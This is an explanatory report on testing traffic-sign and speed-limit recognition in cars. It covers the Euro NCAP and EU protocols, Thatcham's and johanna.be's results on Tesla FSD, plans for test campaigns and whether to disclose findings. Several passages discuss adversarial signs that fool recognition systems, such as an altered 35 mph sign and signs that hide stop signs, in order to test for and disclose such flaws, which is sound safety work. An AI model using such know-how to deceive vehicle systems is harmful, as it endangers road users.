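Euro NCAP's tests are for consumer ratings, so a car can do badly in them and still be legal to sell. Until 2025, the organization checked speed-limit displays on a 100 km route. Euro NCAP chooses the new route, which is at least 2,000 km long and passes through three to five countries, with at least a fifth of the distance in each. It expects the route to produce thousands of test points.

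| | EU approval drive | Euro NCAP, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 400 km, or just over 300 km by agreement | At least 2,000 km |
| Countries | One is enough | Three to five |
| Urban roads | At least 25% | 5–10% in each country |
| Motorways and similar roads | At least 25% | At least 60% in each country |
| Driving in the dark | At least 15% | At least 10% |
| Accuracy by distance | At least 90%, and 80% on each road type | More than 80% |
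| Accuracy by event | No requirement | Printed as "> 80 -10%" |

Euro NCAP's distance threshold looks easier than the EU's, though the two scores measure slightly different things. Euro NCAP counts every kind of speed limit in its distance score and makes no general allowance for conditions the car cannot take into account. But its route contains few urban roads, and it sets no separate minimum for them. A car that was wrong on every urban road and right everywhere else would still score between 90% and 95%.

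The event score covers only the kinds of speed limit that the manufacturer claims the car can handle. A car that ignores all limits for wet roads doesn't lose points in this score if its manufacturer never claimed it could read them. An event is a change in the legal limit, a change in the display, or the first time the car correctly ignores a sign for snow or for another category of vehicle. Above 20 km/h, the display has to change within two seconds before or after the legal limit does. At lower speeds, a change within 10 metres is also acceptable. Both tolerances are in square brackets in the protocol, which in draft standards often means that a value is provisional.

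The threshold for events is unclear. "> 80 -10%" could mean 70%, or it could mean 80% with some 10% margin. Both thresholds carry the note "assuming perfect ground truth", with no explanation of what happens when the ground truth is imperfect. A tester copying the method should ask Euro NCAP which figure it applies, and should not take the thresholds from an older version, such as the draft that Euro NCAP (2024) issued before the new tests began.

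A car can earn up to four of the 40 vehicle-assistance points for accuracy, two for each score. It can earn eight for cruise control that adopts the detected limit, and the rules for those eight set no minimum accuracy. A car that often misreads limits could therefore gain more points by adopting them than it loses for the errors.

Euro NCAP relies largely on manufacturers for evidence on conditional, implicit and electronic limits. To earn points for these, a manufacturer submits a dossier showing that the system works in at least 80% of typical driving in ten named countries, based on drives of about 400 km in each area. The public therefore has to rely most on manufacturers for the least common signs, which an outside tester would most like to know about.

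### Thatcham's three cars

Thatcham Research drove three cars on real roads and published a comparison of the two scores in June 2026. Awan gives the results for the worst and best cars.

| Car | Accuracy by distance | Accuracy by event |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of the three | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Best of the three | 98.39% | 90.3% |

All three cars exceeded the 90% accuracy that the EU requires over the whole distance, but the worst was wrong at about one event in four. Thatcham argues that most drivers wouldn't trust a system this inaccurate, and that even the best car, which was wrong at about one event in ten, isn't good enough for widespread acceptance. Measurements of the display can't confirm these judgements about drivers. A survey of owners, or data on how often they switch ISA off, would be better evidence.

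The worst car had 2.6 times as many failed events as the best (25.7% against 9.7%), but 5.4 times as much distance with a wrong limit (8.7% against 1.61%). If both cars drove the same route, each failure in the worst car continued for about twice the distance on average. A possible explanation is that the worst car more often misses a sign completely, while the best car more often recognises it late.

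Awan does not give the length of the route, the delay that Thatcham allowed or the number of events, which affects how precise the scores are. If there were 100 events per car, the true event-based accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 82% for the worst car and from 83% to 94% for the best. The difference between them would then probably be real, but the scores would not be precise enough to justify decimal places. It is also uncertain how either car would do under Euro NCAP's rules. If Thatcham's 74.3% for the worst car were a Euro NCAP score, the car would pass a threshold of 70% and fail one of 80%.

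All three cars displayed speed limits that don't exist, such as 10 or 100 mph. These errors are easy to score because the tester can recognise them without knowing the correct limit. The filter that Thatcham recommends would remove only this kind of error, so it would miss a false 60 mph reading in a 30 mph zone.

Thatcham criticizes European regulation for measuring accuracy over distance and overlooking the moments when limits change. The criticism is fair for the road drive, but the approval tests with placed signs require the correct limit within two seconds. Those tests are few and use clean signs in good conditions, so they can't show how often a car is late on real roads. Adding a threshold for limit changes to the 400 km drive would close this gap without extra driving, since the technical service already has to know where each limit begins.

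Thatcham's figures are for British roads, so they are weaker evidence that cars approved in the EU perform badly on EU roads. Someone would have to repeat the test on an EU route to find out.

Neither the manufacturers nor the approval authorities appear to have replied publicly to these results. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* reports that Euro NCAP had earlier rated the speed assistance of the MG ZS, the worst performer in Thatcham's tests, as "adequate". Euro NCAP gave the same rating to the BMW 5 Series, which includes the i5. Those ratings date from the time of the 100 km route and cover more than accuracy, so they don't directly contradict Thatcham's results. But they suggest that buyers could learn little from the old rating about how often the display would be wrong.

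### A Tesla in Belgian 30 km/h zones

Errors matter more when the car chooses its own speed. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver watches the road. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved it in April 2026. RDW had conducted more than 1,000 test runs of its own, according to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*.

Belgium carried out further tests before accepting the Dutch approval. EVwire describes a 5,000 km test drive designed to cover situations that differ from those on Dutch roads, including bicycle streets, the detection of built-up areas and supplementary signs. Belgium approved the system in June. According to Belga News Agency's *Belgium approves Tesla self-driving technology for public roads*, the Flemish mobility minister considered a shortened test period enough to assess the differences.

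In July, johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists, drove a Tesla with FSD for about 400 km over three days, concentrating on places with low speed limits. According to the group's *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026), the car exceeded the limit in 55% of the 30 km/h sections tested in the Brussels region, and averaged 44 km/h in those sections. In residential zones, it exceeded the 20 km/h limit in 42% of cases. It also tried several times to overtake cyclists on streets where this is illegal, though the group found it generally cautious and courteous towards pedestrians and cyclists.

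The most important result for sign recognition is that the car's screen displayed a wrong limit in the great majority of the 30 zones. In many cases, the screen showed that the car had recognized the 30 sign but then displayed a limit of 50. Claims Journal's headline, *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026), is slightly misleading, because in these cases the car read the sign correctly but applied the wrong limit.

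The cause is unknown. The software may have used an outdated limit from its map instead of the one on the sign. Or it may have treated the 30 sign as valid only up to the next junction and then returned to 50, a common limit in built-up areas. A test that scored only sign recognition would have missed the error, even though the driver saw 50.

The car's speed alone would not have revealed the error either. At the time, drivers could let FSD exceed the limit by up to 50%, so it could drive at 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone. An average of 44 km/h is consistent with a car that detected a limit of 30 and used this margin, but also with one that detected a limit of 50 and stayed below it. To distinguish these cases, a tester has to record the display, the car's speed and the driver's settings.

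The 55% and 42% figures are not comparable with Thatcham's scores. They are shares of road sections or cases, in places the group chose because they matter to pedestrians and cyclists, and they depend on the car's speed as well as on whether it identified the limit correctly. They do not measure how FSD performs on motorways. Johanna.be also has a cause to promote, but it published videos of some of the errors, and anyone with a similar car can drive through the same zones to check the results.

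The group sent its report to RDW and the Flemish transport ministry on 7 September and published it on 24 September. RDW replied that it would consider the report when monitoring the system, and that conclusions require "a thorough evaluation of all relevant information and context". A spokesperson for the Flemish ministry called FSD "a learning system" and stressed that the driver "remains 100% responsible". Tesla did not respond to Reuters, according to the Reuters report published in Claims Journal. Earlier in September, Tesla had released a study that found its cars do not speed excessively and match the speed of surrounding traffic.

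None of these replies addresses what the display shows. The driver is legally responsible, but a driver who has missed the 30 sign will see a false 50 on the screen instead of a correction. Matching the surrounding traffic is also different from keeping to the legal limit. A car that does 44 km/h in a 30 zone fails against the ground truth even if most drivers do the same.

Some governments had concerns about speed too. According to The Next Web's *Slovenia becomes the sixth EU country to clear Tesla's FSD*, France raised concerns in July about how the system manages speed and later began testing two cars, and Sweden was sceptical for the same reason. On 3 November, RDW approved a cut in the margin above the speed limit from 50% to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), adds that the margin now returns to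 zero each time the car starts, and that Germany had made the 10% cap a condition of its support in an EU vote. Tesla also renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving. Later that month, RDW approved further restrictions, including one that requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel above 130 km/h (San Vicente, 2026, *Fini les excès de vitesse, Tesla met à jour son FSD*).

The lower margin restricts deliberate speeding, but it does not correct a wrong limit. If the car applies the margin to the limit on its screen, a false reading of 50 km/h in a 30 km/h zone still allows 55 km/h, compared with 75 km/h under the old margin. Repeating the Belgian test with the new software would show whether Tesla has also corrected the wrong limits.

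More countries have since accepted the system, including Finland, which recognized the Dutch approval in November (Vimal, 2026, *Finland approves Tesla driver assistance system*). At the end of that month, RDW said that no relevant incident had required it to intervene since April (TecStudio, 2026, *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla*). RDW receives monthly reports, but incidents are a poor measure of this problem, because a car can drive too fast through hundreds of 30 zones without causing one. The EU-wide vote, which johanna.be had expected on 6 October, had not taken place by 1 December. The European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026) gives 15 December as a possible date.

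### What a road test misses

Even a long route contains few examples of a rare sign. If a 400 km drive includes 160 changes of limit and one change in 100 is marked by a particular rare sign, the car will pass that sign 1.6 times on average, with a 20% chance of not passing it at all. An overall score of 95% is therefore almost no evidence of how well the car recognizes that sign. The tester can plan a detour past known examples but should score them separately, because including them would make the total less representative of a typical route.

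Testers also rarely repeat measurements on public roads. If a car misses a sign on one pass, the tester cannot tell whether it always misses that sign or whether a lorry blocked the view. Driving past the sign again can show which, but the tester should also recheck a few signs that the car read correctly. Otherwise, the second visit can only improve the score, because the car has no chance to misread a sign it got right the first time.

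A fixed route makes comparisons easier. Tesla's *Article 39*, a page of evidence for the approval of FSD, describes tests on fixed routes in six European cities, with separate results for different weather and times of day. Tesla uses fixed routes partly because customers choose where to switch the system on and may avoid the places where it does badly, which can bias the data from their cars. An outside tester can use the same method on a smaller scale by driving one loop at noon, at dusk and in the rain. The traffic and any electronic signs will still change between drives, so it is best to compare two cars by driving one behind the other, far enough apart that the first doesn't block the second's view.

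The cause of an error is the hardest thing to establish, because the display rarely shows whether the camera, the map or the rule that chooses between them is at fault. Testers can learn the most where the map is likely to be wrong. If roadworks have lowered a limit from 100 to 60 and the car displays 60, it has probably read the sign, unless it receives live traffic data. If it displays 100, it may have missed the sign, or read it but displayed the map's limit. To find out which, the tester needs to place a sign on a track or test the camera on a bench.

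A road test also measures a car's accuracy only on the day of the test. The European Commission requires manufacturers to maintain the system's accuracy for at least 14 years after building the car, but to provide free map updates for only seven. A ten-year-old car whose owner has stopped paying for updates may do much worse than the new one that passed. The test report should give the car's age and the versions of its map and software. A tester with access to an older car of the same model can drive both on the same route.

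## Planning a test campaign and reporting it

Few testers have the resources to use every method, or need to. The best order for the methods depends on whether the testers want to measure accuracy on ordinary roads, find out how the system performs on poor signs, or look for ways to deceive it.

In all three cases, it is worth first spending an hour driving past unaltered signs to learn which types the car supports, when its display changes and whether it stores signs in memory. Without this check, a tester could spend a day driving past altered stop signs in a car that never displays stop signs, as was true of two of the four cars that Wang and colleagues tested.

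### Which method comes first

To measure ordinary accuracy, the tester should start on public roads. A substitute classifier's errors don't show how often a particular car is wrong, and a bench test leaves out traffic, exits and roadworks. Track tests can then help find the causes of errors. If the car missed most of the signs showing a limit of 30 on the route, driving past one on a track a few times would help show whether the problem is the sign or its surroundings.

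To test damaged signs, the tester can first drive around local roads to see which kinds of damage are common. The tester can then make signs with each kind of damage at several levels of severity, use substitute classifiers to find roughly the level at which recognition starts to fail, and test the signs near that level on a track. A bench is worth adding only if the tester has already checked its results against a real drive.

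A search for deceptive signs should start with substitutes for the production system, because so few candidates are likely to work. Bench tests of a production camera can come next, if the tester has one, followed by track tests. The campaign should end there, because on a public road other people's cars would read the signs too.

Screening may not save time when there are only a few signs to test. At ten runs per sign and three minutes per run, each sign takes half an hour on the track. The 1,500 candidates that Morgulis and colleagues started with would have taken 750 hours, but 12 signs take six hours. Removing three of them by screening saves an hour and a half per car, which may be less than the time needed to set up a television rig. With a dozen signs and one car, the tester can run the classifiers on ordinary photographs instead, or skip screening.

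### A plan for 12 signs

Suppose a tester wants to know how well a car reads 50 km/h signs in poor condition, and uses 12 variants: an unaltered sign, three strengths each of fading, dirt and covering by leaves, a bent sign, and a sign with graffiti. Ten runs per variant, the number used in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, make 120 runs. If each run takes about three minutes, including a share of the time for changing the sign after every third run or so, testing takes about six hours per car.

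A car that misses a sign half the time will almost certainly miss it at least once in ten runs, but a car that misses it one time in ten has a 35% chance of recognizing it every time.

Before the track test, the tester photographs all 12 variants from several distances, runs the photographs through two substitutes and shows them to a few people. The tester should write down the rules for dropping a variant before anyone sees the results. One sensible rule is to drop signs that people can't read, because a car's failure on such a sign is weak evidence of a fault. Suppose this rule removes the heaviest fading and the heaviest dirt.

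Under another possible rule, when both substitutes read two altered signs correctly in every photograph, such as those with the lightest fading and the lightest dirt, the tester keeps one of them, chosen at random, to check the screening. The tester always keeps the unaltered sign and any sign on which the substitutes disagree. For a deception test, the tester would instead prioritize the signs that the substitutes misread most often, and still keep a few of the others.

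The remaining nine variants take four and a half hours. The time saved is enough for 30 more runs, which are probably best used on a sign with mixed results, such as six correct readings out of ten.

To keep the changing light from favouring any sign, the table spreads the nine signs, A to I, over three afternoons.

| | First third of the session | Second third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon 1 | A, B, C | D, E, F | G, H, I |
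| Afternoon 2 | D, E, F | G, H, I | A, B, C |
| Afternoon 3 | G, H, I | A, B, C | D, E, F |

Each sign gets three runs on each of the first two afternoons and four on the last. Its turn comes early on one afternoon, in the middle of another and late on the third. If the tester only reversed the order on alternate days, signs in the middle of the list would never be tested in the earliest or latest light, even though the average time would balance. The tester should also shuffle the order within each group of three.

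Clouds can still change the light, so the tester should set an acceptable range of light levels in advance and repeat every run that falls outside it, whether or not the car read the sign. Repeating only the runs in which the car failed to read the sign would raise its score.

### What a report has to state

Other people can judge a result only if they know the conditions behind it. The table lists the minimum.

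| Item | What to record | What readers can't judge without it |
|---|---|---|
| Car | Make, model, model year and camera or hardware generation | Which other cars the result may apply to |
| Software | Versions of the car's software and map, and the test date | Whether the system has changed since |
| Country setting | The market the car comes from, and its region and unit settings | Whether the car expects these sign designs |
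| Signs | Types, sizes and positions, with a photograph of every variant | Whether a person could read them |
| Speed | True speed, and the distance from which the car approached | How long the camera had to read each sign |
| Light | Light level, weather and direction of the sun | Whether glare or shadow could explain an error |
| Output channel | Display, CAN bus or other source, and the scoring of blank results | What the tester counted as a failure |
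| Runs | The number for each sign, including discarded runs | How much chance could have affected the result |
| Map | The limit shown with no sign in place | Whether the car read the sign at all |

Published tests vary in how much of this information they include. McAfee named the cars and their camera chip, and published a separate list of its tests, conditions and equipment. Morgulis and colleagues give the range of speeds and the output channel, but not the car. Wang and colleagues give the light, speed and number of runs, and explain why no map could have contained their signs. However, readers can't match their results to particular models.

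Omitting the software version from a test report can matter a great deal, as Tesla's cars showed in 2020. That February, McAfee wrote that the newest Teslas did not appear to read signs at all. On 29 August, Tesla began releasing software version 2020.36, which used the cameras to detect speed-limit signs, according to Electrek's *Tesla releases new software update to visually detect speed limit signs* (2020).

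Suppose a tester drove a new Tesla past an altered 35 mph sign ten times that September, and the screen displayed 35 every time. If the car had the new software, it may have read the altered sign correctly. If it had the old software, the number probably came from the map, and the test is no evidence of how the car reads the altered sign. Without the software version in the report, readers could not choose between these conclusions.

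The test date would not show whether a Tesla had the sign-recognition feature, because an update can take weeks to reach every car, according to Electrek. The software version might not be enough either. Not Tesla App's *Update 2020.36* lists the feature for cars with Hardware 3, a particular generation of Tesla's computer, so an older car might not have gained it. A car with the new software could also still use its map, so the tester would need to know what it displayed with no sign in place.

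### Retesting after an update

Testing with the latest software, as IIHS does, is fair to manufacturers and useful to buyers, but the next update may make the result obsolete. The tester should postpone updates until the campaign is over. If one installs automatically during the campaign, the tester should treat the runs before and after it as tests of two different systems.

A retest needs only the unaltered sign, every variant that the car failed and a few that it passed, since an update can also introduce errors. If the car failed three of the nine variants, retesting those three, two others and the unaltered sign would take three hours at ten runs each. The tester should use the same physical signs, stored away from sunlight, at the same site and in the same range of light.

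A second car of the same model that still has the old software makes a good control. If it fails on the same afternoon that the updated car passes, the update probably caused the difference. After a deception test, the tester also has to search for new adversarial signs, since the update may have fixed only the errors already found.

A new camera generation needs a new campaign, starting with the hour in the car, because the supported signs, the memory and the display rules may have changed. The old results still matter to people who own the old cars. Tesla said it would not fix the problem McAfee found on the affected hardware, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (2020). Steve Povolny, a McAfee researcher, added that owners could not upgrade those cars to the newer hardware.

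### Whether to name the cars

A tester who finds a way to fool a car's sign recognition has to decide when to tell the manufacturer and whether to publish. McAfee, whose policy was to inform companies at least 90 days before publication, told Tesla on 27 September 2019 and Mobileye on 3 October. It published the result, naming the cars, on 19 February 2020, 145 days after telling Tesla and 139 days after telling Mobileye.

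Wang and colleagues also informed the makers of all the cars they tested, but agreed with them not to reveal which cars were which. They published a list of five models (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) and said they had tested four of them.

The best argument for not naming the cars tested is that an attacker could use a sign that reliably hides stop signs from a particular car model, and its owners can do little until the manufacturer fixes the problem. A promise of anonymity may also make manufacturers more willing to cooperate.

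But replication becomes much harder. Anyone who wants to repeat the stop-sign result may have to obtain five models instead of one. Wang and colleagues call an earlier result questionable partly because it came from a single unknown car. Their list of five models is an improvement, but readers still cannot check some of their claims.

One study estimates that its results cover at least 33.2% of the TSR systems sold in the United States in 2023. The estimate includes the sales of five brands, but the researchers tested only four. Without the untested brand, the share would be between 19% and 30%, depending on which brand it is. Even that range assumes that every car of a brand has the same system.

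Buyers also lose out, because only one of the five models is known to have failed but they have equal reason to suspect all five, including the one nobody tested. Povolny said McAfee wanted to raise awareness among consumers as well as manufacturers. A Tesla owner who read about the error could stop using the detected limit to set the cruise control. Neither Tesla nor Mobileye had told McAfee of any plan to fix the existing cars, so keeping the error secret for longer would have done little for those owners.

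A reasonable compromise is to withhold the car's name for a set period, long enough for the manufacturer to fix the problem, and then publish it whether or not the manufacturer has acted. In the meantime, the tester could give the name and the signs to a safety regulator or another laboratory, which could repeat the test.

The case for keeping the cars anonymous is much weaker for errors on ordinary signs, because an attacker learns nothing useful from them. Awan gives Thatcham's scores without naming the cars, whereas Auto Express identifies the worst one as the MG ZS. Only the Auto Express account would help someone deciding whether to buy that car.

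### The draft risk profile on NIST's website

Carlton and Eshete's 2023 risk profile for TSR sets out what manufacturers should document. It is on NIST's website and applies the agency's general framework for managing AI risks, but it is marked "Version 0.0" and described in its text as a thesis, so it doesn't have the standing of a NIST standard. It covers cars at automation level 3 and above, which drive themselves at least some of the time, while most of the cars in published TSR tests are less automated.

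Carlton and Eshete ask for test plans with expected and actual results, measurements that a third party can audit, tests with damaged signs, and a note of any differences between the test and real use. An outside tester could supply all of these by following the plan for 12 signs. Carlton and Eshete also ask for a description of the training data, the reasons for choosing the model, plans for updates and a log of incidents, which only the manufacturer and its suppliers can provide. They recommend that manufacturers publish information about the system's design and evaluation at launch and at regular intervals afterwards.

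A manufacturer could also use outside results to correct its list of risks. Carlton and Eshete score each risk by adding its likelihood, from 1 to 4, to its impact, from 1 to 3. They rate misidentifying a sign as unlikely (1) but major (3), for a moderate score of 4. In the Zagreb track test, however, cars misread clean speed-limit signs in 8.8% of passes. Those cars were older and simpler, but if a level 3 car did as badly, "likely" (3) would be a fairer rating. The score would then be 6, which counts as critical and requires a plan to deal with the risk.

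They also want manufacturers to show that the car performs more than ten times better than a human driver, which is harder for an outsider to check. If drivers misread one sign in 100, the system would have to misread fewer than one in 1,000. Showing this at 95% confidence would take about 3,000 passes without an error, or 150 hours at three minutes per pass.
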